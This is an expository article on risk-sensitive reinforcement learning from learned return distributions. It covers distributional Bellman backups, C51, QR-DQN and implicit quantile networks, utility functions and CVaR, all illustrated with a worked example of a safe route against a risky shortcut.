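# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning from learned return distributions

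## What does an agent learn when it learns a distribution of returns?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The standard aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with another summary of the possible outcomes, usually one that gives bad outcomes more weight. To compute such a summary, the agent needs to know more about each action than its average reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent gets this information by estimating the whole probability distribution of the reward it has still to collect.

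Research on risk-sensitive decisions and on return distributions predates modern neural networks. Howard and Matheson published on risk-sensitive decision processes in 1972, and Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trace the study of return distributions to Jaquette in 1973 and Sobel in 1982. For decades researchers used the distribution for particular purposes, including managing risk. The 2017 paper made it the main object of learning, and a series of neural-network agents followed.

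### Returns and averages

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward at each step (which may be random), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

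The return, written Z, is the discounted sum of rewards from some point onward:

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return Z. Z is random because an agent that starts twice from the same state with the same action may receive different rewards and reach different next states, and so end with different totals.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, averages that spread away. The algorithm keeps one number Q(x, a) for each state x and action a, an estimate of the average return from taking a in x and choosing the best actions afterwards. After a step that pays r and leads to state x′, the agent makes the update

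Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α is a small step size. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the reward just received with the estimate already stored for the next state. To act, the agent picks the action with the largest Q, apart from occasional random tries. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, swaps the table of numbers for a neural network, and it learned to play Atari 2600 video games from this kind of update.

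Suppose an agent must choose between two routes. The safe route always returns 8. The shortcut returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −20, representing a crash, with probability 0.05. The shortcut's mean return is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so a Q-learning agent ends up with the entries 8 and 8.5 and takes the shortcut. A route that returned 8.5 on every trip would have the same entry as the shortcut, which never returns 8.5 and risks a crash.

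Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker example with one state and two actions, both worth zero on average. If an agent keeps taking the risky action, with γ = 1/2, its return is spread evenly between −2 and 2. A simulator that gave the risky action a constant reward of zero would get every average right. It would work for a planner that maximises average return, but a risk-averse planner could not use it to tell the two actions apart. Kastner and colleagues also prove that, in general, models that match the true environment only in its averages guarantee optimal plans only for objectives that depend on the average alone.

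### The distributional Bellman equation

Averages obey a recursion that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of whatever comes next. Bellemare and colleagues write the recursion with the expectations taken out:

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R(x, a) + γ Z(X′, A′)

X′ and A′ are the random next state and next action. The equation describes how to generate a return by drawing a reward and a next state and action, drawing one return from the distribution stored for that next pair, multiplying that return by γ and adding the reward. A histogram of many returns generated this way approximates the distribution of Z(x, a). The small D marks equality in distribution, which means that the two sides have the same probabilities but need not be equal on any single run.

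Adding a toll road before the shortcut gives a numerical example of one update, or "backup". The toll road has a single action, which gives a reward of −1 or −3 with equal probability and leads to the start of the shortcut. With γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks the shortcut's returns of 10 and −20 to 9 and −18, and the toll then lowers each by 1 or 3.

| Toll | Return from the shortcut | Total return | Probability |
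|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 8 | 0.475 |
| −3 | 10 | 6 | 0.475 |
| −1 | −20 | −19 | 0.025 |
| −3 | −20 | −21 | 0.025 |

The mean of the four totals is 5.65, the same as the ordinary recursion gives (−2 + 0.9 × 8.5). In the distribution, the crash remains a separate cluster near −20 with 5 per cent of the probability. If the toll road could lead to several places, the agent would first mix the distributions stored for those places, weighting each by the chance of reaching it, and then discount and shift the mixture.

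For a fixed policy, repeated backups converge on the true return distributions from any reasonable starting guess. Bellemare and colleagues prove this using the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between two distributions' quantile functions. A quantile function gives, for each level between 0 and 1, the return below which that share of outcomes falls. For the shortcut, it is −20 up to level 0.05 and 10 above it. Each backup multiplies the largest distance between the estimated and true distributions, across all states and actions, by at most γ.

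The guarantee weakens when the agent improves its policy as it learns. Bellemare and colleagues show this with a final decision between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays slightly more on average. Suppose the gamble pays 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance, and the agent estimates both payoffs 0.02 too low. It then wrongly prefers the sure 0, and the next backup stores a spike at 0 for the preceding state instead of an equal split between 1.01 and −0.99. The error in the distribution has grown from 0.02 to 1, while the error in the mean is only 0.01. Averages still converge at the usual rate. But when two actions tie on average, the stored distribution can alternate forever between their two distributions, and a risk-sensitive agent would care a good deal which one it had.

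### Fixed returns or fixed probabilities

An exact return distribution soon becomes too large to store. In the toll road example, two possible returns became four, and Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) note in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that the number may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Practical algorithms therefore approximate the distribution in a form of limited size and fit the result of every backup to that form.

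C51, the agent that Bellemare and colleagues built in 2017, uses a fixed set of possible returns and learns the probability of each. It is named for its 51 evenly spaced return values, which ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4 in the Atari experiments. For each action, the network outputs 51 probabilities. A backup moves the values off this grid, so the algorithm splits the probability of each moved value between its two neighbours on the grid, with more going to the nearer one. A return of 8.1 falls between 8.0 and 8.4, so three quarters of its probability goes to 8.0 and a quarter to 8.4. The mean stays at 8.1, but the split adds a small spread to a return that had none. The network then trains to match the resulting probabilities, much as an image classifier trains to match labels.

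The designer has to choose the ends of the grid in advance, and the algorithm moves any return beyond them to the nearest end. On the Atari grid, the shortcut's −20 would count as −10, raising its mean from 8.5 to 9. The convergence proof also relied on the Wasserstein distance, which C51's training loss does not minimise. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) partly closed this gap between theory and practice. They linked this family of algorithms to the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, and proved that sample-based versions converge.

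QR-DQN, short for quantile regression DQN, instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so it needs no grid limits. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that outputs N returns per action, each with probability 1/N. The i-th output estimates the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of its share of the probability.

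With N = 20, the levels are 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on. For the shortcut, one output should settle at −20 and the other nineteen at 10, and their mean is exactly 8.5. With N = 5, the lowest level is 0.1, so all five outputs settle at 10 and none represents the crash. Dabney and colleagues used 200 outputs for Atari. According to Marthe and colleagues, one such fit adds a Wasserstein error of at most the range of returns divided by 2N, which for the shortcut and 200 outputs is 30/400, or 0.075. This error is an average over all levels, so the error at a single level that corresponds to a rare outcome can be much larger.

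### How an asymmetric loss finds a quantile

The agent observes one transition at a time, never a quantile, and has to adjust its quantile estimates from those transitions. Minimising the Wasserstein distance to a few samples does not work, because the estimates that best fit the samples differ systematically from those that best fit the true distribution. Dabney and colleagues used quantile regression instead. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett and describes it as well established in statistics but perhaps unfamiliar elsewhere.

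Let θ be the current estimate of the quantile at level τ, and let u be the observed return minus θ. The quantile regression loss is

ρ(u) = τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0.

An estimate that is too low costs τ per unit of error and one that is too high costs 1 − τ. (Dabney and colleagues attach the two weights the wrong way round in their prose, though their formula is right; Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, has both right.)

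Try it on the shortcut with τ = 0.025. For any θ between −20 and 10, the expected loss is

0.95 × 0.025 × (10 − θ) + 0.05 × 0.975 × (θ + 20).

Raising θ by one unit lowers the first term by 0.02375 and raises the second by 0.04875, so the loss rises by 0.025. The estimate should therefore fall until it reaches −20, the correct quantile. It settles there because below −20 every return lies above the estimate, and lowering θ further increases the loss. At τ = 0.5, the same calculation gives a slope of −0.45, and θ rises to 10, the median. In general, the slope equals the share of returns below θ, minus τ. It changes sign where that share reaches τ, which is the definition of the quantile.

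The resulting learning rule raises the estimate θ by ατ for each return above it and lowers it by α(1 − τ) for each return below it. Over a typical hundred trips on the shortcut, with τ = 0.025 and θ between the two outcomes, ninety-five small rises add 2.375α and five large falls subtract 4.875α, so θ falls overall. The size of each step doesn't depend on how far the return is from θ. A crash at −2,000 would lower θ by the same amount as a crash at −20, whereas under squared error, which yields an average, it would lower the estimate by roughly a hundred times as much.

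QR-DQN applies this rule without waiting for complete returns by replacing the observed return with r + γθ′, where θ′ takes the value of each of the N outputs stored for the best action in the next state. Dabney and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that is squared for errors smaller than 1. It is smoother to train on but shifts the learned values slightly, so the shortcut's median would settle near 9.95. They tested the basic rule on a small grid world with random gusts of wind, where they estimated the true distribution from 1,000 simulated runs of a fixed policy. Over 10,000 episodes, the Wasserstein distance between the learned distribution (32 outputs) and the simulated one fell as the theory predicted.

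### Two kinds of uncertainty

The return distribution describes only intrinsic uncertainty, as the C51 and QR-DQN papers both state. Intrinsic uncertainty is the randomness in outcomes that remains however much the agent has learned. For example, the shortcut crashes on one trip in twenty, and more experience won't change that. Parametric uncertainty is the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates, and more data reduces it. A wide return distribution therefore doesn't mean that the agent is unsure of its estimates.

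Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate distribution for each of the two. Suppose the agent does not know the shortcut's crash probability p. For any given p, the mean return is 10 − 30p. If the evidence is consistent with any p between 0 and 0.1, the mean could be anywhere from 7 to 10, so the agent does not yet know whether the shortcut beats the safe route even on average. Luis and colleagues call the distribution of these possible means the value distribution. (The C51 paper uses the same phrase for the return distribution, which has caused some confusion.) As the agent makes more trips, the possible means narrow toward 8.5, while the return distribution stays split between 10 and −20.

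An agent that has taken the shortcut only twenty times has a 36 per cent chance of never having crashed. In that case, its learned return distribution would be a single spike at 10, the same as for a road that never fails, and nothing in the distribution would show that it was based on only twenty trips. Luis and colleagues therefore recommend using parametric uncertainty to guide exploration, and intrinsic uncertainty for risk-averse policies in settings such as medical treatment.

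Some of the spread in a trained network's return distribution comes from the learner rather than the environment. Atari games are deterministic apart from any randomness that experimenters add, yet C51 learned spread-out distributions for them, often close to a bell curve. Bellemare and colleagues say that apparent randomness can come from different game situations that look the same on screen, a policy that keeps changing during training, and approximation errors. They also suspected that the bell shapes came partly from C51's grid. A risk-averse rule would respond to the spread that comes from the learner as though it were risk in the environment.

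### Better scores from the same rule

The first of these agents were attempts to get higher average scores, and they succeeded. Across 57 Atari games, with human performance as 100 per cent, DQN had a median score of 79 per cent, C51 178 per cent and QR-DQN 211 per cent. The means were 228, 701 and 915 per cent. (C51's mean first appeared as 1,010 per cent, until its authors found that overlong episodes of a single game, Atlantis, had inflated it.)

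It was less clear why learning a distribution should help an agent that needs only its mean. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that predicting many probabilities gives the network more to learn from, and that keeping winning and losing outcomes separate makes training steadier. In Space Invaders, for instance, C51 gave a substantial probability to a return of zero for the actions that fired the laser too early and led to defeat. Two years later, *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that the theoretical case was still weak and noted that nearly all the supporting experiments used deep networks.

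C51 and QR-DQN still pick the action with the highest mean, as DQN does. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a network that can estimate the quantile at any level. In the two-route example, a well-trained QR-DQN agent represents the crash at about the right probability, but it then averages its outputs, gets 8.5, and takes the shortcut.

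## How does a utility function turn the same distribution into a cautious or a bold choice?

An agent whose return distribution includes the crash still takes the shortcut if it chooses actions by their average return. A utility function U converts each possible return into a number, and the agent instead chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[U(Z)]. U is increasing, so a higher return always has a higher utility, but equal increases in return can add different amounts of utility.

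The rule comes from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose choices between gambles satisfy four axioms act as if they maximise the expected value of some utility function. (One axiom, independence, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves the preference between them unchanged.) Dabney and colleagues call this perhaps the most pervasive notion of risk-sensitivity. The theorem does not specify the shape of U, which determines how cautious or bold the agent is.

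### Concave and convex utilities

A gamble that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability has an average return of 10. If U(z) = √z, its expected utility is about 2.24, the same as the utility of a sure 5. If U(z) = z², its expected utility is 200, the same as the utility of a sure return of about 14.1. An agent with the square-root utility would therefore trade the gamble for a sure 10, while an agent with the squared utility would keep the gamble.

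A gamble's certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(Z)]), is the sure return that has the same utility as the gamble. Ranking actions by certainty equivalent gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, but certainty equivalents are easier to read because they are in units of return.

Jensen's inequality gives the general result. Let m be the mean of Z. A concave function bends downward, so it never rises above its tangent at m:

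U(z) ≤ U(m) + U′(m)(z − m)

Averaging both sides over Z removes the last term, because deviations from the mean average to zero. This leaves E[U(Z)] ≤ U(m), so the certainty equivalent is at most the mean, and the agent will give up some average return for certainty. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the inequality reverses and the agent will give up some average return for risk. If U is a straight line, the two sides are equal and the agent is risk-neutral.

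Economists measure how strongly a utility function U bends with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −U″(z)/U′(z). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that this coefficient shows how risk aversion changes with wealth, or here with return.

### Expected utility from learned quantiles

With a trained QR-DQN network, the agent applies U to each of the N outputs, θ₁ to θ_N, and averages the results with equal weights:

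E[U(Z)] ≈ (1/N) [U(θ₁) + … + U(θ_N)]

The agent has to apply U to the returns before averaging them. If it averaged first, it would rank actions by their means. With C51, it applies U to each of the 51 grid values and averages the results, weighted by the learned probabilities. For a single decision such as the two-route choice, neither network needs retraining.

A utility function can only weigh outcomes that the network's learned distribution includes. A well-trained network with 20 outputs reproduces the true expected utility of the shortcut. If the network has only 5 outputs and none of them represents the crash, the shortcut's estimated certainty equivalent is 10 whatever U is.

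### Exponential utility

The most common choice in this field is exponential utility,

U(z) = −exp(−az),

where the number a > 0 sets the strength of the risk aversion. Its Arrow–Pratt coefficient equals a at every return. Inverting U gives the certainty equivalent, with log as the natural logarithm:

−(1/a) log E[exp(−aZ)]

At a = 0.1, the shortcut's usual return of 10 contributes 0.95 × exp(−1) = 0.349 to the expectation, and the crash contributes 0.05 × exp(2) = 0.369. The crash has only a 5% probability but makes up more than half of the sum. The total is 0.719, so the shortcut is worth −10 × log 0.719, or about 3.3. The agent takes the safe route, which is worth 8 for any a.

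As a approaches zero, the shortcut's value rises to its mean of 8.5, and as a grows, the value falls towards the worst outcome, −20. It falls below 8 near a = 0.0195, where the agent switches routes. Larger problems have several such switching points. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that a finite set of policies includes an optimal one for every value of the risk parameter, and that the policy usually changes only locally at each switching point.

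The convex counterpart, U(z) = exp(az), makes the agent bold. At a = 0.1, the agent values the shortcut at 9.5. If the safe route returned 9, a risk-neutral agent would take it, but this agent would take the shortcut despite the risk of a crash.

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential criterion to sequential decisions and gave procedures for finding the policy with the highest certainty equivalent over finite and infinite horizons. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with the term "risk-sensitive", which many researchers still use as a synonym for exponential utility.

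Howard and Matheson assumed that adding the same amount to every prize in a gamble adds that amount to its certainty equivalent. They called this the delta property. Exponential utility has it because exp(−a(z + c)) = exp(−ac) × exp(−az), so the constant factor exp(−ac) comes out of the expectation. An agent that has already collected 100 therefore makes the same choice between the routes as one that has collected nothing. Because past rewards don't affect the choice, exponential utility has its own Bellman equation.

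Exponential utility also magnifies errors in the learned distribution. Suppose the lowest of 20 outputs settles at −18 instead of −20. The mean rises by only 0.1, but at a = 0.1 the certainty equivalent rises from 3.3 to 4.3. C51's Atari grid clips the crash's return to −10, which raises the certainty equivalent to 7.2. Marthe and colleagues bound the error in expected utility by a multiple of the steepest slope of U, and for exponential utility that slope grows exponentially with the range of returns.

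Large returns cause a separate, numerical problem. At a = 1, a return of 200 becomes exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) trained networks to predict exponentiated returns in CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. The predictions and gradients nearly vanished in the risk-averse settings and became enormous in the risk-seeking ones. Only one of four settings produced an optimal policy, but all four did once the network represented the logarithm of the prediction and its gradients were normalised and clipped. With quantile outputs, the agent can avoid overflow by subtracting the lowest output from every output before taking exponentials, then adding it back to the certainty equivalent.

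### Normal returns and rare disasters

If the return follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the certainty equivalent has a simple form. Multiplying the normal density by exp(−az) and completing the square in the exponent gives another normal density, with its centre at μ − aσ², times the constant exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2). The density integrates to 1, so E[exp(−aZ)] equals the constant. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/a gives

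μ − aσ²/2.

Marthe and colleagues omit the factor of one half from this result, and Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, omit it from the corresponding approximation for small a. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, and Granados and Pacheco, correctly include it. Omitting the factor is equivalent to doubling a.

For distributions that are not normal, the formula holds only approximately and only for small a. The shortcut has a variance of 42.75, and the approximation soon goes wrong:

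| a | Exact certainty equivalent of the shortcut | Mean minus a × variance / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.27 | 8.29 |
| 0.0195 | 8.00 | 8.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 6.36 |
| 0.5 | −14.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −18.5 | −34.3 |

The formula overvalues the shortcut up to moderate values of a, so an agent using it would not switch to the safe route until a = 0.0234. This happens because a normal distribution with the shortcut's mean and variance would give a return of −20 or worse less than once in 100,000 trips, while trips on the real road end in a crash once in twenty. At a = 2, the formula instead undervalues the shortcut, giving it a value below its worst possible return.

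Variance also counts unusually high returns as risk. A route that returns 7 on nineteen trips out of twenty and 37 on the other has the same mean and variance as the shortcut, so the formula gives both a value of 6.36 when a = 0.1. The exact exponential values are 7.5 for this route and 3.3 for the shortcut. Exponential utility can separate them because its expansion includes every moment of the distribution, and so reflects the shortcut's negative skewness.

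### Very low returns

Other shapes of U can agree on ordinary returns but differ enormously on disastrous ones. The last column below compares the utility lost when the return falls from 0 to −200 with the utility lost when it falls from 0 to −20.

| Utility | Choice | A loss of 200 compared with a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: z | Shortcut | 10 times as bad |
| Quadratic: z − z²/80, flat above 40 | Safe route | 28 times as bad |
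| Exponential: −exp(−0.1z) | Safe route | 76 million times as bad |
| Logarithmic: log(25 + z) | Safe route | Undefined, since utility has no lower limit as losses approach 25 |
| Shortfall below zero: the smaller of z and 0 | Safe route | 10 times as bad |
| Target: 1 if z is at least 9, otherwise 0 | Shortcut | Equally bad |

An agent with the target utility maximises its probability of reaching a set return. It chooses the shortcut, which reaches 9 on 95 per cent of trips, and would do so even if the crash penalty were 2,000. A shortfall utility penalises losses in proportion to their size but treats all positive returns as equal. Quadratic utility is an odd model of caution because its Arrow–Pratt coefficient rises with the return, so the agent becomes more risk-averse as it does better.

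Logarithmic utility needs a reserve (25 in the table) to keep its argument positive. With a reserve of 100, the shortcut is worth 8.26 and the agent takes it. With a reserve of 20, a crash has a utility of minus infinity, so the agent refuses the shortcut however small the chance of crashing.

Exponential utility never rules out a risk completely, but it can come close. At a = 0.1, the agent takes the shortcut if the crash probability is below about 1.2 per cent. If the crash penalty were 200 instead of 20, the limit would be about one crash in six billion trips. No agent could estimate such a probability from experience, so in practice its choice would depend on what its network happened to predict for the extreme tail.

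### The scale of rewards

A value of a has no meaning without a unit of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the switch between the routes moves from a = 0.0195 to 0.00195. An agent with a = 0.01 would take the shortcut before the change and the safe route after it, although the roads are the same. The change would not affect a risk-neutral agent's choice. Logarithmic utility avoids the problem if the designer rescales the reserve as well.

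Shrinking the stakes has the opposite effect. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that, for a broad family of risk-averse criteria that includes exponential utility, the agent approaches risk neutrality as the gambles shrink toward zero. Discounting shrinks the stakes over time. With γ = 0.9, rewards sixteen steps after the start are multiplied by 0.185, so an agent that starts with a = 0.1 then acts as if a were 0.0185. It would take the shortcut at that point, although it would have preferred the safe route at the first step. For this reason, the best policy under exponential utility need not be stationary, as Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) found. The best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed.

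### Returns, rewards and temporal-difference errors

So far U has applied to the whole return. Some algorithms instead apply it to each reward separately and maximise the expected sum of the utilities, which fits easily into ordinary Q-learning. But this objective can give the same value to two environments with very different risks. Suppose an agent receives two rewards, each equally likely to be 10 or −10. The undiscounted total is 20 or −20 if the rewards always have the same sign, and 0 if they always have opposite signs. The expected sum of the utilities is the same in both cases, because each reward has the same distribution. Exponential utility of the whole return, at a = 0.1, gives a certainty equivalent of −13.3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

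Changing the reward function does not solve this problem in general. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no reward based only on the current step can express exponential, quadratic or isoelastic (power-law) utility of the return. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) start from a utility of the full-episode reward, but the designer must separately specify how to allot it over time, and their final algorithm sums per-step utilities. The distinction matters little in their experiments, which mostly leave the rewards unchanged and express risk by reweighting outcomes.

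A utility function applied to the whole return can also express goals other than caution. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on QR-DQN, that optimises expected utilities and was trained to finish Atari Pong at any of several requested scores.

A third approach applies the nonlinear function to the temporal-difference error, the gap between the newer and older estimates in the Q-learning update. *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998) multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ gives negative errors more weight. The estimate for the shortcut settles where the weighted errors average to zero, which is at 8.5 for κ = 0, 5.9 for κ = 0.5 and −5 for κ = 0.9. As κ approaches 1, the estimate falls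 to the worst case.

Neuneier and Mihatsch objected that exponential utility of the return requires policies that change with time, and that no algorithm could learn it from experience without a model of the environment. Later work, such as Granados and Pacheco's agent, has overcome the second objection. Neuneier and Mihatsch's own method, designed to avoid these drawbacks, converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning. They tested it on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to collapse as it rose. The agent invested less as κ increased, and at κ = 1 it never invested. In 10,000 simulated runs from a risky starting point, κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4 reduced losses without significantly changing the distribution of gains.

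Shen and colleagues extended the method to a wide class of functions and compared it with human behaviour. Thirty volunteers played 80 rounds of an investment game with three linked decisions per round. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, applying a utility function to the temporal-difference error improved on ordinary Q-learning by 500 points, while applying one to each reward improved on it by only 23. Most players were cautious about positive surprises and risk-seeking about negative ones. This is good evidence about how people learn, but it does not justify using the method to specify what an agent should achieve.

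A drawback of Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule is that the value depends on when the agent learns the outcome, even if the distribution of total returns is the same. Suppose the driver first finds out whether the shortcut is icy. Nine times in ten it is clear and the trip returns 10. One time in ten it is icy, and the trip is then equally likely to return 10 or end in a crash. The overall crash probability is still 5 per cent, so any utility of the total return gives this trip the same value as the original shortcut. With κ = 0.5 and no discounting, however, the rule values the icy road at −12.5 and the whole trip at 4.4, compared with 5.9 for the original shortcut, because it penalises both the bad news about the ice and the crash itself.

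## How does choosing by quantiles make an agent cautious?

An agent that uses quantile weighting averages its returns with more weight on some parts of the distribution than on others. The returns keep their values, whereas a utility function would change how much each return counts and keep its probability. If the lowest quantiles get extra weight, the agent is cautious, because a crash counts for more in the average than its 5 per cent probability would give it.

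The weights come from a distortion function h, an increasing function with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Outcomes between levels 0.2 and 0.3 normally have a weight of 0.1 in the average. After distortion, they have a weight of h(0.3) − h(0.2). Writing F⁻¹ for the quantile function of Z, the resulting average, or distorted expectation, is

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) dh(τ) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) h′(τ) dτ.

The slope h′(τ) is the weight on level τ. If h(τ) = τ, every level has weight 1 and the result is the ordinary mean.

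On the shortcut, the crash occupies the levels from 0 to 0.05, so its weight is h(0.05) and the route is worth

10 − 30 h(0.05).

The safe route is worth 8 under any distortion, because it returns 8 at every level. The agent therefore takes the safe route once h(0.05) exceeds 1/15, so it only has to treat the 5 per cent chance of a crash as a chance of about 6.7 per cent.

A distorted expectation always lies between the worst and best returns, unlike mean minus variance. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies every quantile by 10, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The designer therefore doesn't have to retune h when the unit of reward changes, as they would have to retune a in exponential utility.

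Some choices don't depend on h. If one route returns at least as much as another at every level, every distortion function ranks it at least as high. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the converse also holds. The shortcut is worse than the safe route below level 0.05 and better above it, so the choice between them depends on h.

### The average of the worst outcomes

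The most widely used quantile weighting is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which averages the worst α share of returns:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ.

Its distortion function is h(τ) = min(τ/α, 1). Levels below α have weight 1/α and levels above it have none.

At α = 0.1, the agent looks only at the worst tenth of trips on the shortcut. Half of those are crashes and half return 10, so the CVaR is −5. For any α of at least 0.05, it is

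10 − 1.5/α.

The risky route's CVaR, the mean of its worst fraction α of returns, equals the overall mean of 8.5 at α = 1. It falls to 8 at α = 0.75, 4 at α = 0.25 and −20 at α = 0.05, where it includes only crashes. Below α = 0.75, the agent takes the safe route. A QR-DQN agent with 20 accurate outputs can compute the CVaR at α = 0.1 by averaging its two lowest outputs, −20 and 10.

CVaR differs from value-at-risk, which is the quantile at level α itself. At α = 0.1, the shortcut's value-at-risk is 10, which does not reflect the crash. Value-at-risk can also make combining independent risks look harmful. At α = 0.06, it is 10 for a single trip but −10 for two independent trips together. With CVaR, the risk of a sum is never worse than the sum of the risks. *Every minute counts* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) gives this property as the reason for preferring CVaR. At α = 0.06,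 CVaR is −15 for one trip and −11.25 for two together, which is better than twice the single-trip value, −30.

Some papers, such as *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020), define CVaR as the mean return given that the return is at or below the α-quantile. This agrees with the integral definition for continuous distributions but not for the shortcut. The shortcut's 0.1-quantile is 10 and every return is at or below 10, so the conditional mean is 8.5, whereas the integral gives −5. The integral is the safer definition for learned distributions, which often put a lot of probability on a single value. Labels also vary. Rawat writes CVaR₉₅ for the average of the worst 5 per cent, which is α = 0.05 in the notation here.

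### A network that takes the level as an input

A network that estimates a fixed set of quantiles has few in the tail. Only two of the 200 quantiles in the Atari version of QR-DQN lie in the worst 1 per cent. The implicit quantile network of Dabney and colleagues instead takes the quantile level τ as an input, together with the state, so it can estimate the return at any level.

Convolutional layers first turn the screen image into a list of features, as in DQN. A separate layer computes an equally long list from 64 cosines of the level τ: cos(0), cos(πτ), cos(2πτ) and so on. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and its remaining layers use the product to estimate each action's return at that level. Dabney and colleagues chose multiplication to force the level and the image features to interact.

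Training relies on a standard fact about quantile functions. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then F⁻¹(U) has exactly the distribution of Z. For the shortcut, U falls below 0.05 on one draw in twenty, and those draws give −20. The network can therefore produce sample returns from random levels. After each observed transition, the algorithm draws several levels τᵢ for the current state and action and several levels τ′ⱼ for the next. For every pair, it computes the error

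δᵢⱼ = r + γ Z(x′, a′; τ′ⱼ) − Z(x, a; τᵢ),

where Z(x, a; τ) is the network's output at level τ and a′ is the action that the agent would choose next. It then applies the quantile regression loss for level τᵢ to each error, adds up the losses over i and averages them over j. Each current estimate thus moves towards its own quantile of the sampled targets.

Dabney and colleagues tested 1, 8, 32 and 64 quantile levels on each side of the comparison in six Atari games. Using more levels for the current state sped up early learning, but eight on each side gave most of the long-term benefit.

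To act, the agent draws 32 levels at random, averages the network's outputs for each action and picks the action with the highest average, so its decisions are slightly random. Even with a perfect network, a risk-neutral agent would draw no level below 0.05 on 19 per cent of its decisions, and would then value the shortcut at 10. On another 21 per cent, it would draw three or more such levels, value the shortcut below 8 and take the safe route by mistake. Dabney and colleagues report that the number of levels made little difference to performance in an informal check, but it would matter for choices as close as 8.5 against 8.

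The agent becomes cautious if it draws the levels from [0, α] instead of [0, 1], which requires no change to the network's architecture. A uniform draw from that interval has density 1/α, so the average output approaches (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ, which is CVaR. At α = 0.1, about half the draws fall below 0.05 and give −20, and the average settles around −5.

Dabney and colleagues also use the cautious rule during training to pick the next action a′, so the network learns the returns of an agent that keeps acting cautiously. A designer can instead train a risk-neutral network and restrict the quantile levels afterwards, but its distributions then describe the returns of an agent that is cautious now and risk-neutral from the next step on.

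Rawat took the second approach in a simulated shop that had to order stock for ten periods and faced occasional surges in demand. Over ten training runs, drawing quantile levels from [0, 0.05] instead of [0, 1] improved the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns from −57.5 to −55.3. The mean also rose, from 34.9 to 36.4, a gap of less than two standard errors. An exact solution that maximised the mean alone did better on both measures, with −51.5 and 40.4. In this problem, errors in the learned network worsened the tail average by more than restricting the levels improved it.

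### Sampling maps and distortion functions

Drawing from [0, α] is the same as drawing u from [0, 1] and querying the network at αu. More generally, a sampling map β turns a uniform draw u into the level β(u) at which the agent queries the network. Every distortion function h has a matching sampling map. To find it, substitute u = h(τ) in the distorted expectation. As τ runs from 0 to 1, so does u, and τ = h⁻¹(u), which gives

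∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) dh(τ) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(h⁻¹(u)) du.

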